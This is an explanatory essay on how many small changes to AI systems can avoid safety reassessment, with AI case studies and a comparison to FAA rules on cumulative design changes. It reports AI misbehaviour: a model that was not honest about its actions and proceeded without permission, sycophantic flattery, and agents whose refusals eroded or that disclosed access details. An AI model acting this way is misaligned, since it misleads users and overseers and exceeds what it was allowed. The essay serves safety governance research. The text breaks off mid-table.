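# When Many Small Changes to an AI System Never Trigger a Safety Reassessment

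## How many small changes can escape reassessment

A safety assessment applies to a system as it was when it was assessed. Aircraft, medical devices and AI systems all keep changing afterwards, so the regimes that govern them need a rule for when to reassess. The rule usually depends on the size of the change. A large change requires a new assessment, while a small one goes ahead with a lighter check or none. A system can therefore change in many small steps, each under the limit, until it differs greatly from the one that was assessed, without ever triggering a reassessment.

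Here, reassessment means a fresh examination of whether the whole system is still acceptably safe, rather than a check of one change. The reassessment trigger is the rule that determines which event or amount of change requires a reassessment, and the threshold is the amount of change at which the trigger applies. The baseline is the version of the system that assessors compare a changed version against. A reset is the event after which earlier changes stop counting and a new baseline applies.

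### What an assessment certifies, and what it costs

In many industries the assessment takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It gives the classic definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". If the system, its use or its surroundings change, the argument no longer strictly applies, so safety engineers expect to maintain the case from early design until the system leaves service.

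Keeping a safety case up to date is manageable in traditional engineering. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, a safety case largely holds from validation until the next design change or certification cycle. AI systems seldom stay unchanged for that long. Their behaviour shifts with further training and new instructions, and many organizations rent the underlying model from a supplier who may update it without telling them.

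The main reason not to reassess after every change is the labour it takes. The review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) took six people about one day a week each for three months, or some four person-months. It covered only one kind of harm, examining the published argument that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to do severe damage by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Products change much faster than that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) have entries for both 29 and 30 October, the first about larger usage allowances and the second about switching between accounts on a phone, a change for which nobody would redo a safety case.

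Rushing an assessment also makes it worse. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed, poorer testing. Leaving the system unchanged doesn't solve the problem, because a model that nobody updates becomes less suited to its conditions as they change (Ferrario and Hatherley, *Update Opacity*, 2026). Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) generally agreed that risk models need updating when the evidence changes substantively, because a fixed schedule alone brings too few updates when change is fast and unnecessary work when it is slow.

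Regimes sort changes by importance. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes targeted regression tests (repeating old tests to check that nothing has broken) after minor changes, and possibly a renewed evaluation when a change affects the robot's body, its physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour. This is reasonable for any single change, but when each change is assessed separately, the approach doesn't track how the changes add up.

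### What can change in a deployed AI system

The model is only one part of what people use. A developer or a customer can alter any of the following, often without touching the others:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers adjust them by fine-tuning (further training on selected data) or replace the whole model.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's request. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a change of this kind to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January.
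- Filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Their makers retrain them as new attacks appear.
- Tools, such as the ability to run code or send messages.
- Retrieval, meaning the documents the system can look up. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI announced both a plugin for analysing business data and connections to three outside file stores.
- Routing, which settles which of several models answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), GPT-5's router can pass a request to a variant that answers without reasoning steps.
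- The computing budget, or how long a model may reason before it answers. Anthropic cut the default in Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 4 March 2026 after internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users complained, and the company reversed the cut on 7 April, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* relates.
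- The permitted uses. A hospital that stops treating a program's output as advice and starts treating it as the decision has changed a great deal, possibly without altering a line of software.

Assessments often cover only part of this list. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case divided the deployed system into eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitors and the people who approve actions. By their account, DeepMind's tests examined only one of these, the language model at the centre.

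### Twelve updates

Suppose that at its last full assessment, an assistant complied with 1.0% of the harmful requests in a fixed test set, and the assessors accepted this rate. The trigger requires a reassessment if a new version's rate is at least 1.0 percentage point higher than the previous version's. The developer then releases twelve updates, each of which raises the rate by 0.3 points. Assume for simplicity that the tests measure the rate exactly, although in practice sampling error can hide a 0.3-point rise.

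| Update | Rise over previous version (points) | Compliance rate | Rise since full assessment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (assessed) | – | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 4.6% | 3.6 |

Each check shows an increase of 0.3 points, below the threshold of 1.0, so no reassessment occurs. Yet the final version would comply with 46,000 out of a million such requests, while the assessed version would have complied with 10,000. The developer has followed the rule throughout and hidden nothing. A single release with the same 3.6-point increase would have triggered a reassessment, so the outcome depends on how the developer divides its changes among releases.

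The trigger in the example compares each new version with the one just before it (stepwise comparison). The alternative, anchored comparison, compares each new version with the last one that assessors examined in full, so it measures cumulative change. Measured this way, the rise passes 1.0 points at the fourth update.

### How the steps add up

The general result follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Write d(i, j) for the distance between version i and version j on some measure, with version 0 as the assessed one. If every step is smaller than a threshold t, then after N steps

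d(0, N) ≤ d(0, 1) + d(1, 2) + … + d(N−1, N) < N × t.

A stepwise trigger doesn't limit the number of updates, N, so it doesn't limit the total change. In the example, twelve increases of just under 1.0 point each could have raised the rate to almost 13%. A stricter threshold only slows this down, since halving t doubles the number of updates needed to reach the same total. Relative thresholds are worse over a long run because the increases compound. Twelve increases of 30%, each measured against the previous version, would multiply the original rate by about 23.

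The same arithmetic applies to measures of behaviour in general. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, defines drift between consecutive versions as the probability that a request gets a different outcome, such as an answer instead of a referral to a human. If each of twelve updates changes the outcome for 2% of requests, the last version may differ from the first on as many as 24% of them, or on none if later updates undo earlier ones. *RADE* offers the statistic as a way to find requests that need inspection, and it works well for that. A threshold on it would limit the change in each update but not the total change over many updates.

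How close the total change comes to N × t depends on the direction of the steps. The total grows in proportion to N when they all go the same way. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance from the start grows only as the square root of N. Twelve steps of 0.3 points add up to 3.6 points in one direction, but typically to only about 1.0 point if their directions are random (0.3 × √12 ≈ 1.04). Real updates probably combine a steady trend with random variation, and the trend eventually contributes more. With an average rise of 0.1 points per update and random variation of 0.3 around it, the two contribute about equally by the ninth update. After a hundred updates, the trend has added 10 points, while random variation has typically moved the total by about 3.

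There are reasons to expect part of the change to be steady from version to version. The DeepMind reviewers note that situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) makes a product more useful, as do some of the abilities that underlie stealth and deception. The safety case relied on the model being weak in these areas, so ordinary product improvements tend to weaken it. This is an argument about incentives, and we can't tell from it how large the effect is for a given model. Other properties may well improve from version to version.

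Interactions between changes can also add to the total. In the worked example the twelve rises sum exactly, because each test ran on a version that already contained every earlier change. But one team may test a new filter while another tests a new tool, both against the same old version, before the company ships the two together. Those separate tests don't measure the combined effect. Twelve changes form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If the average pair added only 0.02 points, the pairs would add 1.32 points, more than the threshold, and no test of a single change would show any of it. Some pairs will offset others, so the sum of separate effects can also overstate the total, which nobody has measured. In a small example, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026 to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of the code, and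 the company withdrew it four days later.

### Three kinds of movement

The system changes in the twelve-update example, but a system can also change without any action by the organization that relies on it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had commercial language models make simulated investment decisions in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Of the four models in the first round, the suppliers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. This shift was towards less bias, but the audit figure no longer described the model, and a fund using the model would have made no change of its own to compare against a threshold.

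A second kind of failure occurs when the system stays the same but its surroundings or use change. A trigger that counts only changes to the system misses these cases. If the assistant's compliance rate stays at 1.0% but people send it ten times as many harmful requests, it complies ten times as often. Attackers also find new methods, and staff come to rely on a tool they were once only trying out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a model inside an AI company may pass from experiment to operational reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

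The third kind concerns the standard of acceptance. Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The stated reason is that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the main consequence, which is that Anthropic ended its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research. This was a large, public change, but standards also change in small steps. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and one of them, in May 2025, amended a footnote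 so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Standards can also slip without any new text, through what sociologists call normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. This kind of slippage is the hardest to catch because it weakens the reassessment itself. If the actual rate has climbed to 4.6% and the rate assessors find acceptable has climbed with it, they can examine the whole system and still pass it.

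### The parts of a trigger

Four choices determine how much accumulated change a trigger lets through. One is the baseline against which each new version is compared. Lee and colleagues' template for keeping a safety case current through updates includes a comparative argument that the new version is no significantly worse than the prior version or an alternative system. This test is stepwise when the comparison is with the prior version. Ferrario and Hatherley propose an anchored test, which measures each version's distance from the system as first deployed and calls for disclosure to users once that distance exceeds a set limit.

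A reassessment trigger can respond only to changes that tests detect. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a hosted model's bias halved between June and August while a related component remained stable, and it warns that a single summary figure can miss such drift entirely. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes.

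The developer also usually decides whether each change counts as large or small. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with new training, tools and workflows. By March the system may be substantially different, yet under the Californian and New York laws they study, the company need not disclose the changes if it judges each one immaterial by its own criteria. The consequences of a classification can also influence the developer's decision. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts one justification for Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, which was that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

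The last choice is when to reset the count of cumulative change. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. A reset is sound when that decision rests on an examination of the whole system, because the examination covers all the accumulated changes. A stepwise trigger resets at every release, based only on evidence about the latest change. Less frequent resets can fail in the same way. If the twelve updates came monthly and the count returned to zero each quarter, it would reach 0.9 points four times but never reach 1.0.

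## What happens when small changes to an AI system add up

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began rolling it back. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

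OpenAI builds such updates from many minor adjustments to the training process, which it tests separately, then combines in one model that it evaluates before launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Adding a signal therefore reduces the influence of the existing ones, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse. The company presented this as an early assessment and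 reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the interaction is plausible but not demonstrated.

OpenAI did test the combined model. Results on its fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

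The whole shift happened within a single release, so a stepwise comparison would probably have caught it if OpenAI had measured sycophancy in both the old and new versions. The company had also classified the change as minor. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reprints the release notes, in which OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds".

After the rollback, OpenAI listed among its lessons that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

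In September 2026, a regression led OpenAI to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had improved on laziness but regressed in two other areas. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Comparing a new version with its predecessor works well when the drop is large and the developer is looking for it, as in this case.

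### Slower regressions in later products

In a more gradual case, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and "gremlin" 52% more often. This didn't look especially alarming, and the company let it pass. The habit grew with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers that didn't.

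The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's own outputs, including those mentioning goblins, become training data and make the model more likely to produce similar ones. The growth was closer to compounding than to addition. Somebody had measured the first step and judged it too small to matter, which is how a stepwise check fails. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Goblins are harmless, but the same loop could presumably amplify a harmful habit.

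An efficiency measure introduced on 26 March was the third cause of Claude Code's decline in spring 2026, along with the cut in reasoning time and the instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several layers of tests.

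According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company struggled to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Based on the dates Anthropic gives, the first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third came after both had been fixed. Much of what looked like accumulation was therefore a series of separate faults that users experienced as one. Checks on the individual changes missed these faults, including several weeks of internal testing on the prompt change. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and removes lines one at a time to see what each does.

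OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), attributed them to a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults rather than a single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A software bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also using compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction in a session.

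The team also tested two months of prompt changes and concluded that they had not contributed to the decline. Two stray newline characters in the model's input had not contributed either. But the investigation was incomplete. In January 2026 a developer reported another regression, which had first shipped on 1 October, a month before the team published its findings (johnzfitch, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*).

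### Repeated fine-tuning on harmless data

Post-mortems cover only regressions that somebody noticed and a company chose to explain. In an experiment, researchers can set the sequence of changes in advance and test the system after each one.

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the effect in two small open models after training on school mathematics, sentiment labelling or code. Newer experiments run several such rounds in a row. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, to five fields in turn, with 5,000 training examples for each. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The table gives the score under ordinary fine-tuning and under SafeAnchor, their method for protecting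 safety during training.

| Latest field | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor | SafeAnchor: fall since previous version | SafeAnchor: fall since original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 91.4 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 | 1.8 | 9.8 |

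Under ordinary fine-tuning, each of the first three fields lowered the score by 13 to 18 points, so the damage was roughly additive. It slowed later only because the refusal rate was nearing its floor. The order of these fields hardly mattered, since the score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. A safety check after each step would have caught the damage after the first field, if the developer ran any safety test after training a model on medical questions.

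The protected model would be harder to catch. If the threshold were a fall of 5 points, stepwise comparison would never trigger a reassessment, because the largest single fall is 2.7 points. Anchored comparison would trigger one after the third field.

SafeAnchor includes an anchored trigger. After adapting the model to each field, SafeAnchor compares its refusal rate with the original model's and runs a short round of safety training if the rate has dropped more than 5% below the original. In the experiments with three fields, this extra training ran after three of fifteen adaptations and added only 1.5 points to the final score. Most of the protection came from keeping training away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety. The trigger responds only to the refusal rate, so a loss of truthfulness or a rise in bias would not set it off.

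Order can matter far more than it did in that experiment. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small open models on code generation, German-language summaries and science questions, again in all six orders. They measured how many of 240 harmful requests each version complied with. The average compliance rate across the orders rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending only on the order.

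The changes interact. Training on the science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when it was the first task, but when it was the last task it raised the rate by 12.9 points in one order and 21.7 in the other. A developer who had tested the science training on the original model would have underestimated its later effect by a factor of about three to five. In one sequence, the second task left the rate unchanged at 30.4%, so a check at that point would have shown no further increase, although the rate was already five times the original.

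Some steps partly reversed earlier damage. Code generation lowered the rate whenever it came last, in one case from 72.9% to 57.9%, but no order brought either model back to its starting level. The rate also rose when the tasks didn't vary. Three successive batches of code raised it by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. It rose much less for a third model, Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

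Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found a way to hold safety nearly constant. In each round, they mixed in 500 safety-related examples and trained the model to match the original model's outputs on them. Mistral ended up complying with 46.7% of harmful requests and Llama with 4.9%, both slightly below where they had started. The method also preserves the original's faults, so Mistral's rate remained high. Training on written refusals instead lowered Mistral's rate to 1.0%, but that version refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound unsafe, compared with 13.0% for the original.

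Scores on the new tasks were similar with and without the safety measures, so they did not reveal any of this. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found a similar pattern, which it calls "silent" degradation. After harmless fine-tuning, image quality and adherence to the prompt often stayed stable or improved while harmful outputs returned. A developer who checks updates only for quality would therefore approve each one.

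Measuring how much a model has changed internally may not solve the problem either. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's internal activity, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked how far this direction turned during training. In Mistral, it turned about as far under ordinary fine-tuning as under training on refusals (cosine similarities to the original of 0.74 and 0.72, where 1 means no change). Yet the model complied with about 70% of the harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 1% after training on refusals. A threshold on the size of the internal change would miss this difference. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also accounts for the direction of change, by tracking the weights' cumulative drift over a training run towards directions associated with danger.

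### Agents that change themselves

Some AI agents change themselves as they work. They store lessons from past tasks, write tools for later use, revise their own instructions or train on data they have generated. These changes happen without a new release, so they don't trigger a reassessment that is required only when a new version is released.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, named the resulting problems "misevolution" and found both gradual and sudden forms. In a gradual case, two small models trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had set themselves. The researchers tested them every ten steps and found that the share of safe answers to harmful requests drifted downwards, although the training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. With tests that close together, each drop could easily look minor even though the overall trend is clear.

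The sudden form appeared in a simulated customer-service agent that kept a memory of past cases. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 to 60 of 100 rounds and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and from then on associated refunds with good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the measurement was coarse, but a stepwise check would detect a jump of this kind soon afterwards. A review of the change itself would probably have missed the problem, because all that had changed was the addition of one stored case with a satisfied customer.

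In the same study, harmless-looking parts of a coding agent's workflow interacted to weaken its refusals. A program optimized the workflow over 20 rounds and settled on having the model make three independent attempts and then select among them. The refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Telling the agent to consider safety when selecting raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

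Shao and colleagues also gave a coding agent strategies that it had distilled from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, and its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat those strategies as references and decide independently raised the rate to 66.9%.

Memory from entirely harmless work is enough to cause such a decline. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from harmless web and household tasks and then gave them harmful ones. Unsafe behaviour increased for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one web benchmark, it rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 23%. The stored experience describes how to complete tasks, and it seems to make agents more likely to act when they would otherwise have refused.

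A control experiment supports this explanation. Stored experience also makes the prompt longer, so the researchers replaced it with extra descriptive instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 38%, while real experience collected during operation had raised it to 51%. Behaviour also got worse when the agents retrieved more entries at a time, although each entry was harmless by itself. When the memory also held examples of refusals, safety declined less, but the agents began to refuse harmless tasks.

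Zhao and colleagues tested household agents every 20 steps and found that unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first, then levelled off. No model returned to its initial level. If a check compared each version only with the previous one and began after the first few dozen steps, it would find little difference because both versions would already be degraded. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

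*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether particular failures come from an agent's own updates by pairing each changing agent with an unchanging copy. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. They ran on three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna). In each of 48 sequences, an agent first carried out ordinary tasks, during which it could revise its instructions, its tools or how it handled memory. The researchers then froze the agent and gave both versions further tasks that could be completed without breaking any safety rule.

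The changed agents committed safety failures with every model and every kind of self-revision, and an AI judge attributed those failures to the earlier updates. The unchanged copies stayed safe. In one example, an agent learned from feedback on one task to include more detail and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need. Each update helped with its immediate task, and the changed agents also completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, so a check of usefulness after each update would have approved most of them. But the failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because the procedure searched for tasks on which the changed agent failed and its unchanged copy did not.

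## How aviation counts earlier design changes

Few of the checks described so far added up earlier changes. US aviation regulations have required adding them up since 2000, because aircraft had been moving steadily further from their original designs while keeping their original approvals.

### Type certificates and the certification basis

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The applicant must show that the design meets the airworthiness standards in force on the date of application. The FAA amends those standards as technology changes and design weaknesses emerge, so it has to record which version of each rule a design has met. The certification basis is this set of rule versions, together with any special conditions and exemptions.

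A manufacturer that wants to change an approved design applies to amend its type certificate. Any other company that wants to modify the aircraft applies for a supplemental type certificate. In both cases, section 21.19 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) determines whether the changed design needs a new type certificate. If it doesn't, section 21.101 determines which version of the standards applies.

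### Why the FAA tightened the rule

Until the early 1940s, even fitting a different engine required a new type certificate and compliance with current standards. This was a small burden on applicants because the standards barely changed from year to year. Once the standards began to change quickly, the requirement discouraged modifications, including some that would have made aircraft safer. The regulator therefore began to require a new certificate only for extensive changes. Applicants making smaller changes could usually keep the original certification basis.

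Some designs then changed greatly through a series of small steps, like the assistant in the twelve-update example. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), a proposal to rewrite both sections, describes two cases without naming the aircraft. One started as a small aeroplane with two piston engines. Successive modifications gave it turboprop engines, a longer and taller fuselage, different landing gear, a reshaped wing and a maximum takeoff weight 42% above the original. Companies other than the certificate holder made most of these changes. The other aircraft, a large jet, became about 40% longer than the first model, with a maximum takeoff weight 92% higher. The FAA had found each step too small to require a new type certificate. Seven successive increases of just under 10% would produce a 92% rise.

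The FAA noted that, in practice, such aircraft had features that met the intent of most current standards, although the procedural rules did not require this. It did not claim that the aircraft were unsafe. It also reported international concern that modified old designs had an unfair advantage over new ones. When commenters objected that a safety regulator should not concern itself with competition, the agency replied that its justification was safety. In the 1997 proposal, it could not quantify the costs or benefits because that would have required forecasting future changes to every kind of aircraft. The case for the rule therefore rested on the argument about accumulated changes rather than on accident data.

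Under the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2000), the latest standards apply to a design change unless the applicant shows that an exception covers it. Previously, the FAA had to show that the old rules were inadequate for a change before it could impose newer ones. More than half of the comments on the proposal came from people worried about light aircraft and the small companies that modify them. The FAA responded by keeping the old rules as the default for changes to aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds and non-turbine helicopters of up to 3,000 pounds.

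The reform also removed a list of changes that automatically required a new type certificate, such as a change in the number of engines. The engine rule was added in the 1950s, after someone had converted a popular single-engine aeroplane into a twin on an amended certificate. The FAA had since granted many exemptions from it, including three in the 1980s for replacing the Boeing 727's three engines with two. A fixed list is easy to apply, but this one covered many changes that the FAA didn't think needed a new certificate. The FAA now judges each case on how much of the old evidence still holds.

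### Four classes of change

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, 2016) sets out a procedure for applying the two sections. Applicants may use another method that satisfies the regulation, but those who choose this one must follow all of it. The FAA still listed the circular as active in 2026. The circular sorts changes into the following classes.

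| Class | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness | Simpler approval, outside section 21.101 |
| Major but not significant | An appreciable effect, but none of the criteria for significance | Existing certification basis, if adequate |
| Significant | The general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions used for certification no longer hold | Latest rules for the change and the areas it affects, with exceptions |
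| Substantial | Most of the existing evidence of compliance no longer applies | New type certificate |

The applicant first identifies the baseline product, which is one specific approved configuration. A model name is not enough to identify it, because manufacturers choose names for business reasons and very different aircraft can share one. The applicant then describes the proposed change and adds all "previous relevant design changes". The FAA uses this term for earlier changes whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in thrust, weight or fuselage length. The baseline product may be a recent version, so including these earlier changes makes the comparison anchored rather than stepwise.

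A change is substantial, and requires a new type certificate, when it is so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" under section 21.19 of the federal regulations, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*. In practice, this means that the models and methods used to show that the old design complied can no longer support an argument that the new design is similar enough. For large aircraft, the FAA's examples include a change in the number of engines, a move from a high wing to a low wing, and a switch from an all-metal to an all-composite airframe. Under the FAA's circular, a series of smaller changes can also together count as substantial. The regulation mentions only "the proposed change", so only the guidance provides for counting earlier changes in this test.

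If the change is not substantial, the applicant can accept the latest standards, and no further classification is necessary. An applicant who wants to use older standards must sort the changes into groups. Changes belong together if one depends on another or makes it necessary. For example, a manufacturer may lengthen the fuselage to carry more passengers, and the added weight may require more thrust. These changes form one group, along with changes to the cabin interior, because a longer cabin affects evacuation. New flight-deck electronics installed at the same time usually serve a separate purpose, so the FAA considers them separately.

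Each group then faces the test for a significant change in section 21.101(b)(1). The current text, in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, requires the FAA to consider a change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". A change is automatically significant if it meets any of three criteria:

- The general configuration is not retained. A longer or shorter cabin is one example.
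- The principles of construction are not retained, as when composite material replaces metal in the primary structure.
- The assumptions used for certification no longer hold. These include the loads, speeds, altitudes and uses on which the original approval relied. Adding cabin pressurization to an unpressurized aircraft would invalidate some of them.

The circular's tables set numerical thresholds for parts of these criteria. For large aircraft, an increase of more than 10% in design weight or in cabin pressurization is significant. For small aeroplanes, an increase of less than 5% in maximum takeoff weight is not significant unless it invalidates the assumptions behind the design. The applicant proposes a classification, but the FAA makes the final decision. By contrast, under the Californian and New York laws that Kwon and Casper study, an AI company judges the importance of its own changes.

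### When the latest rules do not apply

A significant change means the latest rules apply to everything it affects, including parts the manufacturer didn't modify. For example, if a manufacturer adds a fuel tank that alters how fuel moves and how the gauges measure it, the older tanks may also count as affected.

Even then, the applicant can keep an older rule by showing that complying with the latest version would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. The FAA gives the example of new winglets that require a few extra fasteners in the wing's fuel tanks, where the latest rule requires structural protection against lightning. Fasteners with sealed caps may exceed the old rule's requirements without meeting the new one's, and the FAA can accept them if the applicant shows that full compliance would not make the aircraft materially safer. Compliance is "impractical" if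 its cost would be out of proportion to the gain in safety, regardless of the applicant's size or finances.

Applicants can also cite a good service record. One commenter on the 1997 proposal worried that applicants would support an older version of an aircraft with the clean record of a newer version built to stricter rules. The FAA answered in the Federal Register that only the record of the relevant version would count. This restriction is sensible, but a short clean record is still weak evidence about rare failures.

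Finally, the FAA checks that the proposed certification basis is adequate, however the change is classified. For example, an applicant might want to add an electronic display of flight-critical air data to an aircraft whose certification basis has no rules on lightning or strong radio fields. The FAA will require compliance with the later rules on both, even though the change is not significant. The regulator can therefore correct for a threshold that is too high in a particular case.

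### The weight example

In the FAA's example, an aircraft has already had weight increases of 4% and 3%, neither of which led to an upgrade of its certification basis, and the applicant now proposes another 5%. The FAA assesses the proposal as an increase of about 12% (12.5% with compounding), which exceeds the 10% threshold for a large aircraft, although no single increase comes close to it. After the first two increases, the applicant could have added only about 2.7% more before reaching the threshold.

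The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2003), an earlier version of the circular, uses similar numbers to warn that increases of 2%, 4% and 5% may each be insignificant but still add up to a significant change.

The table below continues the example with three later increases. It assumes that the aircraft is large, that the upgrade covers every area affected by the weight, and that there is no other reason to call a change significant.

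| Increase | Count since last upgrade | Total since original design | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% | Not significant |
| 3% | 7.1% | 7.1% | Not significant |
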